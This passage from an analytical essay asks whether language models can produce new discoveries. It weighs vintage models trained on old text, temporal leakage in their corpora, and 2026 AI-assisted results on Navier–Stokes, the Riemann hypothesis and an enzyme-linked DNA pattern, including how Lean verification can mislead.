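| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

For a description 80 bytes long, talkie's figures come to about 91 bits for an earlier event and 128 for a later one.

Llama's surprisal stays roughly flat across decades, so descriptions of twentieth-century events are not harder to predict in general. But its surprisal rises on events after its own cut-off, by about as much as talkie's. English changed very little between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that a rise of this size does not require much new vocabulary. The evidence is weak because it covers only 38 events, and their descriptions may contain an unusual number of new names.

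Part of the rise for TypewriterLM probably comes from the date of each event rather than the event itself. The scored text includes a sentence giving the year, and a year such as 1964 is rare in books from before 1914. If "1964" takes 12 more bits to encode than "1864" and the scored text is 100 bytes long, the date alone adds 0.12 bits per byte, about a third of the rise.

The surprisal of vintage models also starts to rise shortly before the cut-off. People write about an event mostly after it has happened, so training text that stops in 1913 contains far more about 1850 than about 1912. A low surprisal score for an event may therefore partly reflect how often later authors wrote about it.

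### New words and new events

Descriptions of the 1960s contain words such as "laser" and "transistor", which could raise talkie's surprisal even if the events were easy to foresee. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the effect of vocabulary separately. He trained models from scratch on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, the largest with 349 million parameters. He then put 14 later terms and 14 period terms into sentences written in the style of the period.

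The largest model had 3.95 bits per byte on the later terms and 0.89 on the period terms. Bielik, a modern Polish model, had 1.26 and 1.39. New words can therefore cause a much bigger rise than any in the table above, though a typical event description mixes a few of them with many ordinary words.

Old words can also describe new events. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte under Kocur's model, less than the average period term, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. NKWD, the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. The uranium report would be closer to the "Second World War" case, since chemists had been writing "barium" for more than a century.

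Levine and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but they have a model that could help. They trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, using web text instead of old books. For each decade after 1930, one could calculate

excess = (talkie's surprisal − twin's surprisal for that decade) − (talkie's surprisal − twin's surprisal before 1931).

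Suppose talkie's bits per byte rise from 1.1 on descriptions of events before 1931 to 1.6 on those from the 1960s, while the twin's rise from 0.9 to 1.1. Talkie's excess rise is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The other 0.2 of its rise would come from the later descriptions being harder for both models.

The excess would still reflect both new words and new events, because the twin has learned about both. To separate them, researchers could rewrite each description using only words common before 1931, then make a second version with a different outcome, such as the other side winning the war. If talkie's surprisal stayed high after the rewriting, vocabulary would not be the main cause. If talkie assigned the true outcome a higher probability than the false one in well over half the pairs, its training text would have contained some information about what was coming.

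Even this comparison would be imperfect because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, no available model differs from a vintage model only in its training cut-off. The twin learned from clean web pages, while talkie learned from scanned books full of misread letters. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 percent.

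The style of the questions also affects scores. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite part of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, as older prose. On the rewritten questions, the modern Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66 to 54 percent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40 percent.

### Mistaking the new for something old

Kocur also gave his largest model eight openings that lead naturally to a fact from after 1918. The true continuations measured 2.58 bits per byte under this model, against 0.19 under Bielik, so its probabilities reflected that something was unusual. But when the model wrote its own continuations, it replaced each later event with the closest equivalent from the period it was trained on. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It wrote that Poland joined the European Union in 1669, and described this as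 a union between dynasties. It dated the heaviest fighting of the Warsaw Uprising to 1830–31, when an earlier Warsaw uprising took place.

Bruner and Postman's subjects similarly called a red six of spades a normal card. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a base model continues text and nobody asked it whether anything was wrong. Still, the model's answer evidently stays ordinary even when the score is unusual.

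A conversational model could say that it does not recognise an event, but it would help if the model knew where its knowledge ends. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's creators, doubts that it does. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* quotes him as saying that such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cut-off date by introspection. According to the same article, talkie told one user that another world war would begin in 1936 and that flying machines would be in everyday use. It also predicted that the Sun would have stopped shining by 1999. Anecdotes like these don't show that talkie can forecast, because people remember the near misses.

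### Programming from examples

No programming language existed in 1930, so Python is far outside talkie's corpus. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models problems from HumanEval, a standard Python test, with a few randomly chosen functions in the prompt as examples. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts, but improved slowly with size.

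All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. The model copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

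The 100 attempts make that hard to judge. If a model made this change in only 3 percent of its attempts, for no good reason, it would still solve the problem with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

In that case the test software would supply the evaluation that Sutton thinks imitation lacks. It would be more informative to know how often the model wrote a minus sign compared with other small changes, and whether it did so less often when the task was not to reverse something. The result does fit Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' idea that a model can extend patterns from its prompt, even when the material is entirely new to it.

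### Leaks from later text

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through, which they call temporal leakage.

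Later text can enter an old corpus through wrong dates in library catalogues, or through modern introductions and footnotes added to old books. Text-recognition software built on modern AI models is more accurate than other tools, but also riskier, because it can insert modern facts into a scanned page.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their likely sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882, and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s or later could be dated to the eighteenth century. Scientific journals are also long-running series, so this kind of leak is a particular risk in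 a test about physics.

Strict filters can wrongly exclude old texts. In Kocur's corpus, an old encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the software had misread 1289, and a text about a loan from 1908 mentioned 1968 because the repayments ran until then.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked models what they knew about events from their test and counted the answers that added a correct detail. The conversational version of talkie added one for 53.3 percent of events before its cut-off and 0.9 percent of later ones, or about nine out of 1,025. For one conversational version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. A few of the correct answers about later events could be lucky guesses.

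A corpus can contain leaked text even when the model recalls few events from after its cut-off. If TypewriterLM can recall only a fifth of the events before its cut-off, it would presumably also miss most of the later events that leaked into its training text. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as vintage models get larger.

Even a very small share of text from after the cut-off could spoil a test. The documents Kocur identified as certainly later than his cut-off made up 0.04 percent of his corpus. The same share of talkie's 260 billion training tokens would be about 100 million tokens, enough for 10,000 physics papers of 10,000 tokens each.

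### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to find out whether a model could work out newer physics from older physics, and described the results in the 2026 essay *Machina Mirabilis*. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.

One of his prompts concerns the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In nineteenth-century wave theory, light delivers its energy continuously, so brighter light should produce faster electrons. In experiments, brighter light released more electrons but not faster ones, and light below a certain frequency released none, however bright it was. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. The energy of each packet, *E* = *h*ν, depends on the frequency ν and not on the brightness.

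Hla gave GPT-1900 the observations and the assumptions of classical physics, and asked which assumption fails. Before instruction tuning, the model favoured classical concepts. Extra training on physics text strengthened this tendency, as one would expect if the text trained it to predict classical explanations. After Hla applied reinforcement learning, with a modern model as the judge, GPT-1900 sometimes answered that light comes in disconnected parts.

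Hla thinks parroting is the most likely explanation for this small apparent rediscovery, and he is probably right. Adding irrelevant assumptions to the prompt threw the model off. The original prompt had already collected the anomalies and narrowed the cause to a short list. The judge had also been trained on modern physics, so its rewards could pass on part of the answer even if the training text contained no modern sentences.

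The idea that light comes in parts was also old. Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books explained why physicists had abandoned his theory. The phrase could therefore have come from GPT-1900's training corpus. Einstein's proposal was new in linking a packet's energy to the light's frequency, and a better test would check whether the model can produce that link.

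Researchers could check whether the model is only repeating a learned answer by giving it similar prompts in which continuity holds but another assumption fails. If it still identified continuity as the false assumption, the reinforcement learning would have taught it to default to that answer. They could also repeat the training with a judge that scored only logical consistency and had no access to modern physics.

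### Probabilities compared with written answers

A vintage model may also have learned more than it can express in writing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They wrote 866 questions and took the correct answers from 187 texts of the period. The answer might be a missing phrase, a fact, or a passage that an Indian historian could have written in 1922.

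The first test compared the probabilities that models gave to authentic answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. The base version of talkie did best, choosing the authentic answer for 39.5 percent of the fill-in questions and 44.0 percent of those on knowledge and inference, compared with 18.2 and 34.1 percent for its modern twin. Some of this advantage comes from style, because a web-trained model tends to give higher probability to modern wording even when it is wrong.

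The order reversed when the models had to write their own answers. The conversational version of talkie scored 6.3 out of 100 on the fill-in questions, compared with 93.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 22.6 on knowledge and inference, compared with 96.1. The gap was smaller for longer passages, at 32.9 against 71.4, and even the best modern models tended to produce pastiche.

If talkie fails an Einstein test by not writing down a new theory, its training text might still have led it to assign that theory a higher probability than its rivals. To find out, researchers would have to measure those probabilities as well as read what the model wrote.

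Chronologic also reports how well reasoning models judge their own answers. When they had to choose between the authentic answer and a poor answer of their own, they chose the authentic one 71 to 84 percent of the time, so recognising a good answer was easier for them than producing one. But these models were also trained on the following century's books, so their skill with period writing is no evidence of what they could have done without those books.

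### What failure at this size can show

Models trained only on old text can currently make very little sense of later events and discoveries. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions from school exams, most with four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent, TypewriterLM 27.9 percent and talkie 35.6 percent. A model that has trouble with school science would not find general relativity even if text were enough in principle.

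These models also took little computation to train by modern standards. A common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token gives about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about fifteen times as much computation as talkie, and GPT-1900 about a fiftieth as much.

If a model of talkie's size failed to find the theory, that would be only weak evidence that text is not enough in principle. Someone who thinks text is enough might still give a model of that size only a 1 percent chance of success, and so expect failure with 99 percent probability. Someone who thinks the chance is zero expects failure with 100 percent probability, so seeing one should barely change either person's mind. A success would be strong evidence that text is enough, provided that leakage could not explain it.

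Larger vintage models would make failures more informative. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to train a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the models of 2026.

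### A decisive version of the test

Nobody knows how many parameters the test requires, so it would be better to make the model pass a qualifying exam than to set a minimum size. The model should be able to solve unfamiliar physics problems of its period. It should also be able to derive the bending of light when the prompt includes the equivalence principle, because otherwise we would learn nothing from its failure to invent the principle. Researchers could also remove from the corpus a discovery made before the cut-off and test whether the model can rediscover it. If the model can rediscover an easier result, its failure on a harder one is more informative.

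Old text alone may not be enough to reach that level. Kocur uses a common rule of thumb that efficient training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. A corpus that stopped in 1906 would contain fewer than a trillion tokens. Researchers could make up some of the difference with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a proof checker to grade the model's work, since this need not teach it any later physics. The model would then no longer be trained only on existing text, so they should also test a copy without the extra training.

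Testing whether a model could arrive at general relativity would require a corpus containing the relevant science, including German, French, Italian and Dutch journals up to the end of 1906. TypewriterLM's dedicated collection of scientific papers supplies only 70 million tokens, about 0.13 percent of its corpus, although its library books also cover science. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German.

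Researchers should control leakage by dating every journal by volume and keeping modern models out of the later training. TypewriterLM's developers reduced the risk by allowing only answers built from words in the historical source passage, plus common function words. Researchers could also train copies of the model on corpora with one, ten or a hundred later physics papers deliberately added. If ten papers were enough for a model to produce the theory, an audit that could miss ten papers would be too weak.

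Unlike Hla's, the prompts should not indicate that anything is wrong. The model could receive a thousand original reports from after its cut-off, most of them routine, with an ordinary task such as advising a laboratory on what to study next. Some would describe real anomalies, such as the 1909 finding that some alpha particles bounce back from thin gold foil, which led to the discovery of the atomic nucleus. Others would contain mistakes, such as Felix Ehrenhaft's 1910 claim to have measured electric charges smaller than the electron's. A model that flagged both kinds equally often would be detecting strangeness without distinguishing discoveries from errors.

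Researchers should decide how to score the output before they see any of it. They should count false alarms, and the model should choose its own best answer, because people who pick a good one from 10,000 attempts are supplying part of the judgement themselves. Numerical predictions would help to distinguish a complete theory from a partial one. Einstein's 1911 calculation predicts that starlight bends by about 0.87 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun, while general relativity predicts about 1.75 and also accounts for the previously unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

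Researchers should also give the test to a copy of the model trained on text up to 1925. If that copy explained the anomalies well and the copy trained on text up to 1906 did not, despite passing the qualifying exam, the missing text would be the most likely reason. The test should cover many discoveries besides general relativity, because one failure on the hardest discovery would not show where the model's ability ends.

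## Whether systems built on language models have produced unprecedented findings

Vintage models are still too weak to show what old text makes possible, but researchers have been applying much stronger systems to problems that nobody had solved. A single counterexample would refute the claim that such systems never find anything new, provided that it came from the kind of system the claim describes.

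A counterexample to the claim that no model trained only on text can produce a new and correct finding needs a new finding, a reliable check that it is correct, and a model that learned only from text. A proof by a model that also went through reinforcement learning would not refute this claim, but it would refute the broader claim that no system built on a language model can produce such a finding, unless a person had supplied the main idea. Sutton and Collins do not make the broader claim, because Sutton exempts systems that can evaluate their output and Collins exempts closed domains such as mathematics.

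A system that solves one open problem in a thousand refutes the claim that systems built on language models never produce unprecedented findings, even though it fails on the other 999. Those failures still matter a great deal to anyone paying for the attempts.

### Connecting papers that nobody had read together

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson argued that the scientific literature contains discoveries that nobody has made, because the pieces are in papers by different groups of specialists. His work started a field called literature-based discovery. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the field's history, describes his method. If some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, a connection between A and C may be a new hypothesis.

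Some papers reported that fish oil improved blood circulation. Others described Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that makes fingers and toes go cold and numb. Swanson suggested that fish oil might relieve the syndrome, and a 1989 clinical trial supported the idea. In 1988 he suggested that magnesium might relieve migraine, and later trials supported that too.

Swanson drew his hypotheses from published text, and evidence from patients confirmed them. But he did the reading himself, and having Raynaud's syndrome and frequent migraines helped him know where to look. Such guidance matters because following every link produces far too many candidates. If fish oil is connected with 200 other terms, and each of those with 200 more, there are 40,000 paths to consider. Researchers who later tried to recover the fish oil hypothesis from word counts alone found that they needed prior knowledge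 to pick it out. Arrowsmith, the program that Swanson developed with Neil Smalheiser in the 1990s, requires the user to enter both A and C and searches only for the B that connects them, so the user must already suspect a connection.

### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

In *Nature* in 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues published a better test of what text alone can provide. They trained a model on 3.3 million materials science abstracts published between 1922 and 2018, and used it to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn a temperature difference into a voltage.

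They used Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word by predicting which other words appear near it. There were about 500,000 words, including chemical formulas, and each vector had 200 numbers. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2014 that this procedure approximately compresses a huge table of pointwise mutual information, which for words *a* and *b* is

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

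Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of finding the two words close together. If each word appears in one of every thousand short stretches of text, they would appear together by chance in one of every million. If they actually appear together in eight of every million, their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The full table would have 250 billion entries, but the word vectors contain only 100 million numbers, so words that appear in similar contexts have to get similar vectors, even if they never appear together. A compound that nobody has called thermoelectric can therefore have a vector close to that of "thermoelectric", for instance because abstracts about it describe the same crystal structures and electrical properties as abstracts about known thermoelectrics.

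Tshitoyan and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and "thermoelectric" is (3, 4). A compound at (4, 3) has a cosine similarity to it of 24/25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Ranking every formula this way gives a list of candidates, some of which have never appeared in a paper on thermoelectrics.

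To test the list, they trained new vectors for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only the abstracts published up to that point, and then checked which candidates later researchers had studied. A compound in the top 50 was on average eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. Three of the top five candidates from 2009 had positive measurements within about a decade.

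The factor of eight overstates the method's success. Compared with random materials that had a band gap, a property that useful thermoelectrics generally need, the top 50 were only three times as likely to attract a study. Much of the advantage therefore came from avoiding materials that a physicist would have rejected at once. A compound can also attract a study without proving to be a good thermoelectric, so the vectors may partly have predicted what researchers would choose to study. However, a compound's rank did correlate with its power factor, a measure of how much electrical power it can deliver.

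This is still the best counterexample to the claim about models trained only on text. No reinforcement learning, human ratings or external verifier shaped the vectors, and the list contained correct claims that no earlier abstract had made. Researchers chose the property, picked out the unstudied compounds and measured them. But the findings were modest, since each one added a member to a known class of materials, and the vectors did not show which compounds were new. The essay argues that all methods of this kind, including large language models, can only measure which things occur together more often than expected.

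### Open mathematical problems

The mathematical results of 2026 are much more significant. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased model disproved this in May. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, outside mathematicians checked the proof, which gives an infinite family of arrangements with more unit distances than the conjecture allows. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics.

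Felin and Holweg expect a language model to side with the most common view in its training text. Most mathematicians had expected Erdős to be right, so a model bound by the majority view should have kept trying to prove him right. A second case may be similar. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on algorithms' speed that computer scientists had long assumed. Experts were still working out what the result meant.

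Announced successes are weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. When OpenAI published ten more results in August, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. The mathematician Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI results in general at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. In one controlled test on 68 open problems posed by Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other systems solved none.

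On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, and this time it disclosed how many problems the model had been given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000. If each group counts as one problem and partial progress counts as success, the success rate is roughly 9 percent. This rate is not comparable with the one for the 68 problems above, because the problems are different and the model is stronger.

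Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised another 14. As of late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

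The manuscripts are hard to read, even for specialists. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The result may still be correct, since a weaker model may fail to follow a stronger one's argument. This suggests that asking another language model is a poor way to separate discoveries from errors.

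OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people could have done little to steer the work. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The equations of Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, with units chosen so that the density is 1, they are

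∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force. The second equation prevents the fluid from being compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth, or a proof that they sometimes do not.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had found a fluid flow whose speed becomes infinite. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that gets thinner and faster without limit, although its total energy stays finite. This is the "forced" version of the problem, which the official rules allow.

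OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the work went:

1. People chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's million-dollar problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite.
2. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 of them spent roughly 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which have no viscosity, and found a flow that breaks down.
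3. The staff saw this result, moved agents over from other problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to turn it into a Lean proof.

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens. If the group of 10,000 agents had produced all of them, each agent would have written 13 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. On this account, the people involved decided which direction looked promising and spread good ideas between groups, but did not supply the proof. Choosing directions and spreading good ideas are part of what Sutton means by evaluation and selective retention.

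Lean was used only at the end, so it did not pick the right proof out of thousands of wrong ones. The agents must have judged for themselves that they had finished, perhaps with help from running code. This is evidence against the idea that a language model always needs an outside verifier to recognise its own good results. But the model was far from a base model, and it may have learned to judge proofs from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

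The originality of the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems with the help of an OpenAI model, and they alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, and points out that the two sides solved different versions of the Euler problem. But it concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot search for such a leak because the work was unpublished.

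### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. The kernel isn't trained on text and doesn't judge steps by how plausible they look, so it doesn't share a language model's mistakes.

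It certifies only the proof that it receives. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can mislead. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0 while *p*(0) = 1. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true and Lean was right to accept the proof, but anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would be mistaken.

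Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order *m* using derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4, while the closest Lean theorem needs order *m* + 5. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen told a reporter that the Lean code itself probably contains a solution. In November, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, an AFP report in Gulf News, reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but needed further vetting.

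Discoveries also differ in how much of the judging is left to the verifier. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems and reports solving 400, and Lean accepts 380 of those proofs. The model has judged its own work well. If it had instead reported solving all 4,000 and Lean had accepted the same 380, it would have produced just as many correct proofs, but Lean would have done all the judging. Researchers could better tell which case OpenAI's model resembles if the company published everything the model had claimed to solve, including the claims that failed. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems.

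### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians consider the most important open question in their field. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper.

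The proof has passed its checks. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

1. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
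4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, as long as set theory is sound.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, again made with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the length of the shorter one as about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it the next day and found no errors. Alpöge later admitted that he was joking when he said a written version of the Lean proof would exceed 250,000 pages.

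The proof still lacks an explanation that people can follow. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account with the help of three AI systems, but several of its steps have no readable proof yet. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards a prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether to give the prize to Alpöge, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thinks no human yet fully understands the proof.

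Alpöge deserves part of the credit, because he guided the work for about six weeks and directed Claude towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and he has said that it often "outpaced" him. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he doubted any human was about to find the proof. The result therefore shows that systems built on language models can contribute something essential to a major discovery. It does not show that Claude would have found the proof by itself, and it is not evidence about a model trained only on text.

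### A repeat pattern around a known enzyme

On 23 September Anthropic announced the first discovery from a molecular biology laboratory it had set up earlier in the year. There, agents based on Claude read the literature and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test by experiment. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeated DNA around an enzyme. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but according to Anthropic nobody had described this pattern. The company compared it to the pattern that led to CRISPR, a method of editing genes.

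The announcement angered some biologists. One argued that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. The history of CRISPR supports this argument. Researchers first noticed its repeats in the 1980s, but it took about twenty years for anyone to demonstrate that bacteria use them to fight viruses. By Kuhn's standard, which requires recognising both that something exists and what it is, the agents' pattern would be at most the start of a discovery.

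Critics also pointed to earlier research and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, according to MIT Technology Review Japan. If that research had already described the pattern, the agents' finding was not new, though they might still have reached it independently. Anthropic could check this by repeating the 21-hour run with agents that cannot read the earlier research, using a model whose training ended before it appeared.

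The agents searched DNA sequences, which are measurements of nature, and people did the experiments. So even if the agents were the first to find the pattern, that would not refute the claim about models trained only on text.

### What the closed-domain reply concedes

Sceptics can reply that mathematics is a special case, because its rules are fixed and a computer can check the results. Collins extends this to much of molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" science. Researchers in it agree about which entities exist and how they interact, and mainly lack the resources to explore all the combinations. On his view, neither the Riemann hypothesis nor a new pattern around an enzyme is much of a guide to sciences where people still have to settle what counts as data.

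In a related objection, a physicist writing for Science 2.0 argues that a valid proof settles a question in mathematics, but a theory of physics can be consistent and still not describe our universe. He would be more impressed if an AI system publicly made a numerical prediction of a new phenomenon, with error margins, before anyone had collected the data. A match with known data would impress him less, because the data might have been in the training set and the developers might have tried many theories before publishing the one that fitted.

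The proof about Yang–Mills theory illustrates his point. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved it mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted this on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, though they admitted that they did not fully understand the written proof. But physicists had already trusted the theory for decades because its predictions agree well with experiments. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

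These are good reasons not to expect the same success everywhere. But a sceptic who exempts closed domains can no longer say "never", only that AI systems make no discoveries outside those domains. That may be true, but it can be tested only if the sceptic marks the boundary in advance. Boundaries of this kind have moved before. When the Clay Institute announced its prize problems in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. That may have been a fair description of computers at the time, but it is no longer accurate.

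Results can be checked in both mathematics and physics (astronomers checked general relativity during the eclipse of 1919), but the two fields differ in how long a check takes. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is right. If a check takes a second, a computer can go through all 10,000 in less than three hours. If each check takes a laboratory a month, going through them all takes more than 800 years. A system that relies on a verifier to find its good ideas could therefore do very well in mathematics but be useless in a laboratory, unless it could recognise most of the bad ideas before anyone tested them. The Navier–Stokes account suggests that a model can judge its own proofs, but the weak agreement between models and scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues makes it doubtful that this skill extends to untested hypotheses.

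### Noticing what nobody had flagged

Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute posed problems that defined exactly what to look for. Solving a problem someone else has posed can take great originality, but it doesn't require noticing that anything is odd. Hahn and Strassmann did have to notice something odd, because nobody had asked them whether uranium could split.

Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find questions that specialists had overlooked, which goes beyond solving problems it is given. An overlooked question in mathematics still differs, however, from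 an observation that contradicts a theory.

Willison also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to have Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that it found some. The prompts asked for hard findings rather than easy ones. Nobody had pointed out the particular weaknesses, but the model had been told to look for some. AutoDiscovery has no research question, but its designers also told it what to look for by defining surprise and rewarding the system for finding it.

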